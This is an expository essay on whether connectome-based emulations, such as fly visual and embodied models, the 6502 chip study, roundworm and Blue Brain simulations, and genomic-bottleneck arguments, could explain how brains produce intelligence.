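*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. A fly's eye repeats nearly the same circuit hundreds of times, so the researchers assumed that all neurons of one type share the same properties. This left 734 unknown numbers, whereas a model without the connectome would have had more than a million.

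The researchers showed the network videos and trained it to estimate how each part of the image was moving. Training used gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each unknown number in whichever direction reduces the error. A small second network translated the neurons' activity into an estimate of motion, but it received activity from only one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. The team didn't train on recordings of neural activity, so they could fairly test the network against recordings from 26 earlier studies.

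Some visual neurons respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. For all 32 cell types whose response biologists already knew, the typical prediction across the ten best models was correct. The models also identified the fly's known motion detectors: T4 cells, which respond to moving bright edges, and T5 cells, which respond to moving dark ones.

Lappalainen and colleagues then removed information to find out what each success depended on:

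| What the model had | Brighter or dimmer? | Sensitive to direction? | Which direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training | good | good | good |
| Full wiring, random settings, no training | good | poor | poor |
| Training and cell-to-cell wiring with signs, but no synapse counts | good | good | poor |
| Training, but only a list of which cell types connect | poor | poor | poor |

The wiring alone, including which connections excite and which inhibit, was enough to predict whether cells prefer brighter or dimmer light. Predicting their preferred direction also required training the network. Training could not replace detailed wiring data, since networks built only from which cell types connect predicted poorly even after they had learned the task.

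The trained model also shows how a T4 cell detects direction. Light on one side of the cell's field of view excites it quickly, while light on the other side inhibits it after a delay. An edge moving in the preferred direction excites the cell before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving the other way triggers the inhibition first, so the inhibition can cancel the excitation. Experimenters had already found this mechanism. The model also predicted that T4 cells with the same preferred direction strengthen one another's responses, which researchers had largely overlooked.

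Even the full wiring and training did not determine how the network would work. The team trained 50 versions and looked at one subtype of T4 cell that responds to upward motion in a real fly. In some versions the cell preferred upward motion, in some it preferred downward motion, and in others it had no preference. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the upward versions and 5.316 for the downward ones, a difference of less than half a percent. More accurate versions tended to be more realistic, but a network can perform the task almost equally well when these cells prefer the opposite direction, so performance alone is weak evidence that a model works like the animal. Recording from one cell type in a living fly is enough to reject the wrong versions.

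### Eon's fly in a simulated body

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and then eating. The announcement that Human Progress reposted attributes these behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims.

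The system combines the model from Shiu and colleagues with an existing simulation of a fly's body. It runs in steps of 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the software activates matching sensory neurons, and the brain model computes which other neurons fire in response. The software then reads a few output neurons: two types for turning, one for walking forward, one for grooming, and MN9 for feeding. Separate controllers turn these signals into movements, which change what the fly senses at the next step.

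The controllers generate most of the walking movement. Engineers trained them to imitate the movements of real flies, so the brain model influences when the simulated fly turns or speeds up but not how it coordinates its six legs. Eon Systems compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. A real fly controls its walking with more than 1,000 descending neurons and a nerve cord, but the model has no nerve cord.

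The team also chose by hand how strongly each stimulus activates its neurons and how much each output affects the body. They added the visual model from Lappalainen and colleagues, but Eon Systems calls its activity "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. The brain model does link sugar to feeding and dust to grooming, but Shiu and colleagues had already shown this in a model without a body.

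Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the same body in this way might produce a walking fly. He said nobody could tell whether Eon's network was more accurate than a random one, because the company had not published the details. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had released the brain model's code but not the code connecting it to the body.

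Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made a similar point in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a simulation of the roundworm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body. They assigned signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The virtual fly walked very realistically, although a worm has no legs. They argue that a randomly connected network would have done just as well in place of the worm's neurons, because all the learning took place in the trained network.

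Their experiment does not show that Eon's whole model is meaningless. The wiring clearly matters for the model's feeding response, since shuffling it nearly always stopped MN9 from firing. But realistic walking is no evidence that the brain model is accurate. A direct test would be to put a shuffled connectome into Eon's system and see which behaviours remain.

Philip Shiu, now head of engineering at Eon Systems, accepted much of the criticism. He told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon also warns against taking its results as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

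### Flies playing video games

The male fly connectome that Google and Janelia released in September 2026 prompted many game demonstrations. TechSpot describes how the software engineer Alex Wormuth connected it to the shooting game *Doom*. Each frame of the game stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and the program converts the resulting activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, two dopamine neurons receive a pulse, which HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* describes as a way to reinforce good play. However, if the connections are fixed, the pulse only adds some activity, and the model can learn from it only if the programmer also supplies a rule for changing the connections.

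Another developer, Jessica Paquette, used the connectome to play *Super Mario 64*. In her video, according to Gizmodo (2026), Mario jumps around and repeatedly bumps into walls.

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. In some, the developer had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program could have learned the game without it. In others, the developer had changed the connectome's own connections through training. Mineault argues that the fly's wiring is irrelevant in both cases. The developer of a demonstration that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* largely conceded this, saying that it was overtrained on one track and didn't work on others. A system that responded to what it saw should also work on new tracks.

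Mineault still welcomes the public interest, and he thinks the new connectome could greatly improve simulations. It includes the nerve cord, so modellers could send signals to a virtual body through the fly's own wiring instead of a trained controller. Getting that to work without altering the wiring is still a research problem.

### From fly circuits to general intelligence

Biologists have started to learn about particular circuits from models of the fruit fly brain. They have used the models to find that a group of taste neurons suppresses feeding, and to propose how a few cells could set the rhythm of walking.

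But in each case the researchers started with a behaviour they could already identify and measure. Lappalainen and colleagues also needed to know what task their circuit performs, because they trained their model on it. Nobody can specify what the human cortex does well enough to train a model that way.

Wiring probably explains more of a fly's behavior than it would of a person's. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar from one animal to the next and that their wiring drives much of what they do, whereas learning drives much of what the mammalian cortex does. Even the walking result may not apply to mammals, since some studies suggest that their rhythmic movement comes from large networks instead of one small dedicated circuit.

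These frozen emulations cannot learn. The visual model was trained, but by gradient descent rather than by a learning rule found in flies. Experimenters therefore can't use these models to find out which parts of a brain general intelligence needs. They would have to start with a model that can learn unfamiliar tasks, then remove parts until it no longer can.

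## Whether a complete copy of a brain would explain intelligence

The fly models are partial and cannot learn, so they don't show what researchers would discover from a complete copy. Even if researchers had an accurate emulation of a human brain, including its ability to learn, and could run any experiment on it, they would still have to explain how it works. This has proved hard even for computer chips and artificial neural networks, where researchers can inspect every part.

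### Marr's three levels

Neuroscientists often discuss understanding in terms of three levels that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio set out in 1982. The computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it follows, and the implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, describe the adder inside a computer chip, which makes a good example. Its problem is to find the sum of two numbers. Its procedure is the one children learn at school, except in binary: start with the right-hand column, write down a digit, and carry to the next column if necessary. If the digits in a column are $a$ and $b$ and the incoming carry is $c$, then

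$$s = (a + b + c) \bmod 2, \qquad c' = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a + b + c \ge 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the digit to write down and $c'$ is the carry to the next column. To add 3 (011) and 1 (001), the adder writes 0 and carries 1 in the first column, does the same in the second, and writes 1 in the third. The answer is 100, or 4. At the implementation level, a few transistors form a logic gate, which combines signals by a fixed rule, and several gates form the adder for one column.

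Knowing one level doesn't necessarily reveal the others. A child who counts on her fingers adds by a different procedure, and a mechanical calculator can carry digits with gears instead of transistors. Someone who had only a list of the transistors and their connections might never guess that the circuit adds.

An emulation supplies the implementation level directly. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) calls detailed simulation of people a speculative "brute-force path" to artificial general intelligence. The method is brute-force in that it could in principle skip the upper two levels.

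Marr thought the lowest level was not enough. *How brain scientists forgot that brains have owners* recounts that he compared studying perception through neurons to studying a bird's flight through its feathers alone. He also thought experimenters need a theory of what the brain is computing before they can interpret their data. Without one, according to *Remembrance of things perceived*, they can end up making circular claims, for example that the cerebellum does whatever people without a cerebellum cannot do.

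An emulation would let researchers study a whole working brain as well as its individual neurons. They could record every neuron while the emulation solved problems, and intervene anywhere in it. The dispute is about whether they could use this access to work out what problems the brain is solving and the procedures it uses to solve them.

### A computer chip as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I and the Commodore 64 used this processor, and Atari's games console used a near-identical version. They took the idea from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio.

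Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and mapped the connections between its 3,510 switching transistors, which make up the chip's connectome. Programmers used this map to write a simulator that computes the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, accurately enough to run the original games. The simulator meets Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of an emulation.

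The chip's "behaviours" were three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them, so Jonas and Kording studied ten simulated seconds of each game starting up. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one.

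If a neuroscientist got this result from an animal, she might think she had found the neurons responsible for a particular behaviour. Jonas and Kording jokingly suggest that there may be a "Donkey Kong transistor". But the chip came out in 1975 and the game in 1981, so the chip's designers did not build any part of it for the game. The transistors belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders. Suppose one of them handles the carry from the fourth column to the fifth, and only *Donkey Kong* needs that carry while starting up. Disabling the transistor would then stop only *Donkey Kong*, even though its function is not specific to that game.

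Jonas and Kording also treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike, and found transistors whose firing rate depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed. In an animal, this would suggest that the cell helps to process brightness, but none of the five transistors they present as examples has a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness.

They also averaged the activity of neighbouring transistors, much as an electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons. The averages looked a lot like brain recordings and had rhythms that differed between regions of the chip. Neuroscientists have proposed that such rhythms coordinate communication between brain areas, but on the chip they were by-products of the computation.

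Next, Jonas and Kording looked for the flow of information using Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity. The method correctly detected that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, which holds results. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during *Pitfall*, and during *Donkey Kong* it indicated communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

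A method that reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying patterns did better. One pattern followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. However, Jonas and Kording identified these patterns by comparing them with 25 signals whose purposes they already knew, and no one has such a list for a brain.

The methods fell short because they showed which transistors were necessary or active together, whereas an engineer explains the chip by what each module takes in, what it puts out, and how the modules work together to execute an instruction. Disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one sum instead of running a game, which uses many modules at once. Jonas and Kording add that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

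Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes a method that might have worked. An experimenter would apply voltages to one transistor until she knew how it behaved, then do the same with small groups until she recognised the logic gates. She could then test larger circuits, such as adders, and use the wiring diagram to fit them together. But this method depends on the system having modules that people can recognise. Benster argues that biologists understand single neurons reasonably well but don't know the brain's next level of organisation, or whether the brain has a neat hierarchy at all.

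The chip study is therefore evidence against a set of methods, but it doesn't prove that a complete copy of a brain would remain unexplained. Jonas and Kording make this point themselves, and recommend the chip for developing better methods. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) followed this suggestion. It trained a program on known causes and effects in one part of the chip and tested whether the program could infer them in another.

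### How far a chip resembles a brain

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some of the audience loved it, while others told him he was attacking a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports objections to comparing the chip with a brain from Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute. Brains are partly random and have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. Evolution shaped them over millions of years, while a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications. A chip also runs whatever program someone loads, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware", and it changes whenever the animal learns. Sejnowski concludes that methods suited to one may not suit the other.

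Several of these differences should make the chip easier to understand. The chip has one kind of transistor and does exactly the same thing each time, while a human brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. If a method fails on a few thousand identical, predictable transistors, its users need a reason to expect it to work on 86 billion varied, noisy neurons.

Sejnowski's point about software is stronger. No transistor could be specific to *Donkey Kong*, because the game was never part of the chip. But a brain stores what it learns in its own connections, so some neurons may be specific to a particular skill or memory. Others have a fixed job from birth, like the motor neuron that lifts a fly's proboscis. The "Donkey Kong transistor" mistake is therefore less likely in a brain, at least for parts close to the senses or muscles.

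Even so, correlations have misled researchers in real brains. Benster describes an experiment by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues, who moved stripes beneath larval zebrafish to make them feel that a current was carrying them away. The team recorded nearly all the neurons in the brain as the fish swam to hold their position, then used a laser to destroy small groups of cells whose activity correlated with the swimming. The effects varied widely, and damage to one area that biologists thought was important for swimming and posture made the fish swim more often.

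Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told Science News that neuroscientists can link functions to brain areas but still don't understand how the brain computes. The chip study exposed the same gap, which exists whether or not brains are like chips.

### The roundworm after forty years

Sceptics of brain emulation often bring up the roundworm *C. elegans*. Its wiring diagram was published in 1986, after 15 years of work, but there is still no convincing simulation of the worm. If a lack of theory were the reason for this, the worm would be a real-life version of the chip study.

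A Japanese-led project in 2005 simulated the worm's movement, using machine learning to estimate quantities that nobody had measured. OpenWorm, a volunteer effort that began in 2011, combined the wiring with models of the channels in each cell's membrane and a simulated body. Its virtual worm can crawl, but signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so the neurons get no feedback about its movement. A newer model called BAAIWorm sends signals both ways and reproduces the animal's zigzag path. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) calls OpenWorm and BAAIWorm remarkable given their limited funding, but says their behaviour is still limited and often inaccurate.

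Zanichelli and colleagues mainly blame missing data. The 1986 diagram was a composite of several worms and showed connections but not what passed through them. OpenWorm's builders had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's membrane channels, so they borrowed values from other species. Many of the worm's neurons appear to pass on smoothly varying signals instead of firing spikes. One of the best sets of recordings covers about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 worms, each recorded for 16 minutes at fewer than two frames a second.

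The wiring also leaves out a large part of the communication between the worm's neurons. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one by one with light and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without crossing a synapse. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have matched 461 pairs of peptides and receptors.

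The roundworm isn't a fair test of whether a complete copy of a brain explains anything, because no one has had a complete copy of the worm's. The history of roundworm research mostly shows that a wiring diagram isn't a complete copy. Missing theory plays a smaller part, as Zanichelli and colleagues also attribute OpenWorm's limits to gaps in biologists' understanding of how the worm turns what it senses into behaviour.

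Better data could also produce a good model without producing an explanation. A team led by Quilee Simeon trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead without using the wiring or any biology of the neurons. Such networks are useful for forecasting, but researchers would still have to find out what procedure the worm's neurons follow.

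### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Modellers of mammal brains faced the same problem on a far larger scale. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. The European Union's Human Brain Project took on related goals in 2013, with a budget of roughly €1 billion over ten years. Schons credits the work with useful tools and data, but says that several of the original goals were harder to reach than expected. One of Blue Brain's models had 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the number in a rat's brain if a rat has three times as many neurons as a mouse.

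Missing data again explain much of this. The modellers had synapse-level maps of at most a cubic millimetre of rodent brain, so they had to make assumptions about which neurons connect. They did have expertise on synapses. Blue Brain's founder, Henry Markram, was one of the first to study spike-timing-dependent plasticity systematically, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from a book critical of the project's prospects.

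The modellers also had no good way to tell whether a piece of simulated cortex was working properly. Fly researchers can check whether their model extends its proboscis in response to sugar, but no rodent brain model yet controls a simulated body, and nobody can state precisely what a given patch of cortex computes. Modellers can compare the simulation's activity with recordings from animals, but a match is weak evidence, because a chip running *Donkey Kong* can also produce brain-like rhythms. With a definite theory of what cortex does, a team could have tested a much smaller model against it.

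Theory therefore deserves more of the blame here than in the worm's case. *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017) treats the chip study as a test of the approach behind the large brain projects. The comparison is fair for the approach but less fair for the final result, because the projects never had anything like the complete wiring diagram that Jonas and Kording started with.

### Artificial networks that researchers can read completely

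Artificial neural networks are a better test than either the worm or the chip. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that they resemble brains in important ways, since each unit adds up weighted inputs from others and the network gets its abilities from training. But researchers can read and alter every connection in an artificial network, so if they can't explain a result, the reason can't be an unrecorded brain region or the animal's mood.

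This access has already corrected some of neuroscientists' assumptions. For decades they took a cell's strong response to one thing, such as a face, as a sign that the cell mattered for recognising it. Lindsay cites studies of artificial networks in which such selective units mattered much less than expected, and in which strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. Checking this in a living brain would take far longer.

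Complete information occasionally leads to a compact description. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives an example with 5,000 artificial neurons, connected so that their combined activity could vary in only six independent ways. Analyzing the network's spontaneous activity could recover those six dimensions and how they changed over time. But unlike a brain, the network was linear, meaning that its response to two inputs together was the sum of its responses to each.

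Interpretability researchers, who study how trained AI systems work inside, have made progress on harder cases. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses grokking, in which a network appears only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly becomes good at examples it has never seen. Researchers have measured the network's complexity during this change by estimating how short a description of the network could be. Complexity usually falls, which suggests that the network has replaced memorised answers with a more general method.

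This shows that training can make a network simpler to describe, and researchers could detect the change because they had access to the network at every stage. But measuring a drop in complexity is much easier than working out the network's new method. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the whole field as "pre-paradigmatic", with a growing number of intriguing results but little agreement on a framework or even on its main concepts. Researchers can measure, rerun and alter language models at will, which is everything they hope to do with an emulation, but they still have only partial explanations of how the models work.

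### Explaining how a brain learns

Perhaps researchers are trying to explain the wrong thing. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that a programmer can write fewer than 100 lines of code, simple enough for students to understand, to define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network contains millions of connection strengths, and no one can explain in comparably simple terms how it tells a cat from a dog.

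The short part consists of an architecture, an objective and a learning rule. The architecture is the overall plan of the connections. The objective is what training tries to improve, usually by reducing some measure of error $L$. The learning rule can be as brief as gradient descent, the method that trained the fly's visual model:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $w$ is the strength of one connection and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. The fraction gives the change in error for a small increase in $w$. The same line applies to every connection in the network, whether it is learning to recognise cats or to play the board game Go.

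Lillicrap and Kording think the trained network is hard to explain because the world is complicated. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No one has found such a short set of rules for Go, despite centuries of instructional books. As of 2019, researchers could not readily shrink networks that sort everyday photographs to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody could understand the shrunken versions either. People know that balloons are often rubber, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. Facts like these don't follow from any simpler principle, so a brain has to store them.

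Many neuroscientists hope to describe the brain at an intermediate level, as physicists use temperature and pressure to describe a gas without following its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this can work for complicated tasks. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose all trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and still affected by events as far back as the animal's birth. They therefore want neuroscientists to study how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. Poggio makes a similar argument in a passage quoted in *Modeling the Synchronization of Multimodal Perceptions*, where he calls learning algorithms "deeper and more useful" than the details of what an animal has learned.

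The argument is persuasive for knowledge of balloons, but less persuasive for everything else a brain does. Lillicrap and Kording accept that good models are possible for simple tasks, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns. Feeding and walking in flies may be similar cases, since evolution supplied most of the wiring. Lillicrap and Kording also accept that real brains could be easier to explain than artificial networks, for example because brains are more modular. Lindsay replies that it should be possible to describe a trained network, or a brain, more briefly than by listing all its connections and activity. Grokking partly supports her view. It also isn't certain that the brain's learning rule is short.

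If Lillicrap and Kording are right, a frozen emulation would do little to explain intelligence, because it preserves what the brain has learned but not how it learned. An emulation that can learn would contain the learning rule, but only because its makers had already measured the rule and programmed it in. Even then, they might not know what the rule is for. They could program a synapse to strengthen when one neuron fires just before another without knowing what objective this serves, and the objective wouldn't appear anywhere in the program.

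An emulation would be far more useful for testing an explanation than for finding one. Jonas and Kording note that the right idea about a system's structure would be fairly easy to check but hard to find among so many possibilities. Researchers could remove parts of the rule by which an emulation learns, as they removed neurons from the fly's walking circuit, and see what the emulation no longer learned from the same experiences. To study the most basic abilities, they would have to start with a copy of an immature brain, because an adult brain has already learned them.

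## Whether the brain runs on a few simple principles

Some researchers think the cortex learns and thinks by one fairly simple procedure, which it uses for everything it does, including sight, speech and planning. If this idea, called the core algorithm hypothesis, is true, someone who worked out the procedure in one small patch of cortex would understand much of what makes people intelligent, and could write it down in far less space than a map of a brain needs. If the cortex instead relies on hundreds of unrelated mechanisms, researchers would have to find them one by one, and each would be less useful to an engineer.

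### Evidence from the cortex

The cortex looks similar almost everywhere. In people it is a sheet two to four millimetres thick, and most of it has six layers, each with similar kinds of cell from one area to the next. Signals from the senses arrive mainly in the fourth layer, pass to the layers above, and leave for the rest of the brain mainly from the two layers below. The areas for touch and hearing both follow this plan.

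In 1957 Vernon Mountcastle, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, reported on experiments in which he pushed electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that responds to touch. If an electrode went straight down, the neurons along its path responded to the same kind of touch on about the same part of the body. If it went in at a slant, what the neurons responded to changed every half a millimetre or so. Mountcastle concluded that the cortex consists of vertical columns that each work as a unit. In 1978 he proposed that all of them perform the same basic operation, which would mean that the visual cortex handles vision only because it receives signals from the eyes.

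If he was right, a patch of cortex that received signals from a different sense should learn to handle them. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested this in newborn ferrets by making fibres from the eye grow into the pathway that normally carries sound. As the animals grew up, neurons in their auditory cortex began to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in visual cortex do. In 2000 the team reported that ferrets trained to tell lights from sounds still recognised a light as a light when they could see it only through the rewired pathway. But the map of angles in their auditory cortex was less orderly than the one in a normal visual cortex, and they saw less sharply with it.

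Human brains can adapt in similar ways. One woman, blind from birth, read Braille fluently until strokes damaged her visual cortex on both sides, after which she could feel the dots but could not read them. Children who suffer damage to the left side of the brain around birth often develop language on the right instead. Reading also suggests general-purpose learning, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and evolution has had little time to produce a mechanism for it.

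In 2023, the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed classic studies of this kind and argued that a brain area deprived of its usual input only makes more use of abilities it already had. This would limit what the rewiring experiments prove. But if auditory cortex could already process the angles of lines, different areas have more in common than their usual functions suggest, which is still some evidence for the hypothesis.

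### The versions of Hawkins and Byrnes

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, has written the best-known account of what these principles might be. In *On Intelligence* (2004) he argued that the cortex constantly predicts what the senses will report next. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021) he proposed that each of the roughly 150,000 columns in a human cortex learns models of whole objects by recording where each object's features are.

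Suppose someone reaches into a dark cupboard and touches a curved rim with one finger. The column that receives signals from that finger has learned that cups, bowls and jars all have such a rim, so it keeps all three as possibilities. When the finger moves down and touches a handle, the column rules out the bowl and the jar, because only the cup has a handle there. If several fingers touch the object at once, their columns can compare possibilities and may identify the object from a single grasp.

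For this to work, each column has to track where its patch of skin is relative to the object. Hawkins suggests that columns do this with something like grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal walks around a room. Biologists found grid cells in an evolutionarily older region beside the hippocampus, a structure needed for memory. There is little evidence that every column contains an equivalent.

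Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, applies the hypothesis to only part of the brain. He thinks that the cortex and some other structures start out with no useful knowledge and acquire all of it by learning. He estimates that these structures make up more than nine-tenths of the human brain's volume. He also thinks the cortex runs a single "uniform-ish" learning algorithm. The genome still determines which areas connect to which, and it may give them different settings, such as how fast they learn.

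By contrast, Byrnes expects the hypothalamus and brainstem to contain a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. These groups supply the innate drives, which he considers important for making AI safe. He estimates that biologists carefully characterise about ten groups a year, so 3,000 would take three centuries at that rate. Someone could therefore discover how people learn long before anyone understands their innate drives. His forecast of a sudden takeoff in machine intelligence depends partly on the learning algorithm being simple.

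### How much wiring fits in a genome

A common argument for simple principles is that the human genome is far too small to hold a wiring diagram of the brain. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA. Each is one of four possibilities, so it can hold two bits of information:

$$3.1 \times 10^{9} \times 2 = 6.2 \times 10^{9} \text{ bits}$$

That is about as much as an old compact disc holds, as *Lost in translation* points out.

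To write the wiring out in full, one would go through the neurons in order and name the target of every synapse. Naming one neuron among 86 billion takes $\log_2(8.6 \times 10^{10}) \approx 36.3$ bits. A human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses, so the list would need

$$1.7 \times 10^{14} \times 36.3 \approx 6.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

or about a million times the capacity of the genome.

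Even under more generous assumptions, the list of connections would not fit in the genome. If each neuron could connect only to its 100,000 nearest neighbours, identifying a target would take 17 bits, and the list would still be more than 400,000 times too long. *Lost in translation* uses an even lower estimate of one bit per synapse, or about $10^{14}$ bits in total, which is still about 16,000 times too many. These figures leave out the strengths of the synapses. The comparison also assumes that the whole genome is available for wiring the brain, although it has to build the rest of the body too.

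The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, but the genome of an animal with a small brain could in principle do so. The roundworm, for example, has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 synapses, so a list of its connections would take about 58,000 bits. Its genome holds around 200 million bits, enough for more than 3,000 copies of that list.

Human wiring must therefore come from compact rules for growing a brain, together with experience and chance. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) puts the number of human protein-coding genes at roughly 20,000, or one for every four million neurons. A gene can affect so many cells because it works through general rules. For instance, every cell of one type may carry a protein that attracts fibres from every cell of another type. One such rule can set up millions of connections without specifying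 each one.

*Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. If so, most of the detail in a human connectome reflects one person's history, and researchers looking for general principles would have to pick them out from a far larger amount of individual detail.

### The genomic bottleneck

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) called this limit on inherited information the "genomic bottleneck". He argued that most animal behaviour is already encoded in the genome, and that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains. He did not take the bottleneck as evidence for one clever learning algorithm. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives examples of innate behaviour: newly hatched turtles head for the sea, mice react to looming shapes, and human babies recognise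 face-like shapes while still in the womb.

Zador and his colleagues later built a bottleneck into artificial neural networks, in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They gave each neuron in a large network a label. A much smaller network, standing in for the genome, calculated the strength of the connection between any two neurons from their labels. The smaller network could not store every strength separately, so training had to find patterns it could reuse.

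The small network could generate a large one that, before any training of its own, performed nearly as well as a fully trained network. For more complex problems, the generated networks also adapted better to new tasks. Zador and his colleagues suggest that the bottleneck favours simple circuits that a brain can reuse. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar result on two small tasks, one of them a test of short-term memory. Networks generated through a bottleneck performed as well as directly trained ones, but their connections were far more compressible.

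These experiments make it more plausible that evolution would build a large cortex by repeating one circuit, since that takes little genetic information. They also suggest that much of an animal's ability could lie in the brain's starting arrangement. If so, a learning rule would be much less useful without it. The networks were tiny compared with a brain, and their designers chose the compression method, so the experiments don't show which kind of rules real genomes contain.

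### Compact rules may be numerous and hard to find

The genome can hold much less information than a list of the brain's synapses would need, but it has room to encode thousands of separate mechanisms. Suppose the brain has 3,000 types of cell, and the genome contains a table of how strongly each type tends to connect with every other. The table has $3{,}000^2$, or nine million, entries, so at ten bits each it needs 90 million bits, about 1.5% of the genome. If only a tenth of the genome does anything useful, the table takes up about 15% of that tenth.

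A short rule can still be hard to discover. A modern cipher can turn a 128-bit key into gigabytes of apparently random output, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the key from the output. The comparison may be too pessimistic, since nobody designed the brain to be secret, but it shows that researchers cannot infer from the size of the genome how long finding the brain's rules will take.

The brain's principles would be hard to find by reading the genome. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to a trained neural network, in which genes are the nodes and the ways they switch one another on and off are the connections. Evolution has adjusted the strengths of these connections over many generations. If the comparison is right, the instructions for a piece of cortex are spread over many interacting genes, and biologists shouldn't expect to find a passage of DNA that specifies the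 learning rule. The genome also describes how to grow a brain, so a scientist who understood every step would still have to explain how the finished brain thinks.

### Evidence for many different mechanisms

The cortex is only roughly uniform. The fourth layer is thick and subdivided in the primary visual cortex but hard to see in the motor cortex. Pyramidal cells are the main type of cortical neuron. In monkeys, those in the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning, can have more than ten times as many sites for incoming synapses as those in the primary visual cortex.

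Columns are less regular than Mountcastle's theory suggests. Some squirrel monkeys have a visual cortex divided into bands that respond mainly to one eye or the other, while others have hardly any bands and seem to see just as well. Mice have neurons that respond most to lines at particular angles, but they are mixed together instead of sorted into columns. This is a bigger problem for Hawkins, whose theory depends on what each column does, than for Byrnes, because neurons could follow the same learning rule without any columns.

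An atlas of the human brain published in 2023 sorted cells by which genes they use. It found 461 broad groups and more than 3,000 finer ones, and much of the variety was in the midbrain and hindbrain. This variety makes a single procedure for the whole brain unlikely. Its location fits Byrnes's division fairly well, since he expects the specialised mechanisms to lie mostly outside the cortex.

Intelligence also depends on structures whose circuits are quite different from those of the cortex. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, arranged in a repetitive pattern. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides can barely form lasting memories of new events.

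Researchers at Harvard showed in 2015 that rats trained to press a lever twice with a precise pause in between could still do so after their motor cortex was removed. But rats that lost the motor cortex before training could not learn the task. A model of the motor cortex alone would therefore include something essential for learning this skill but not everything needed to perform it.
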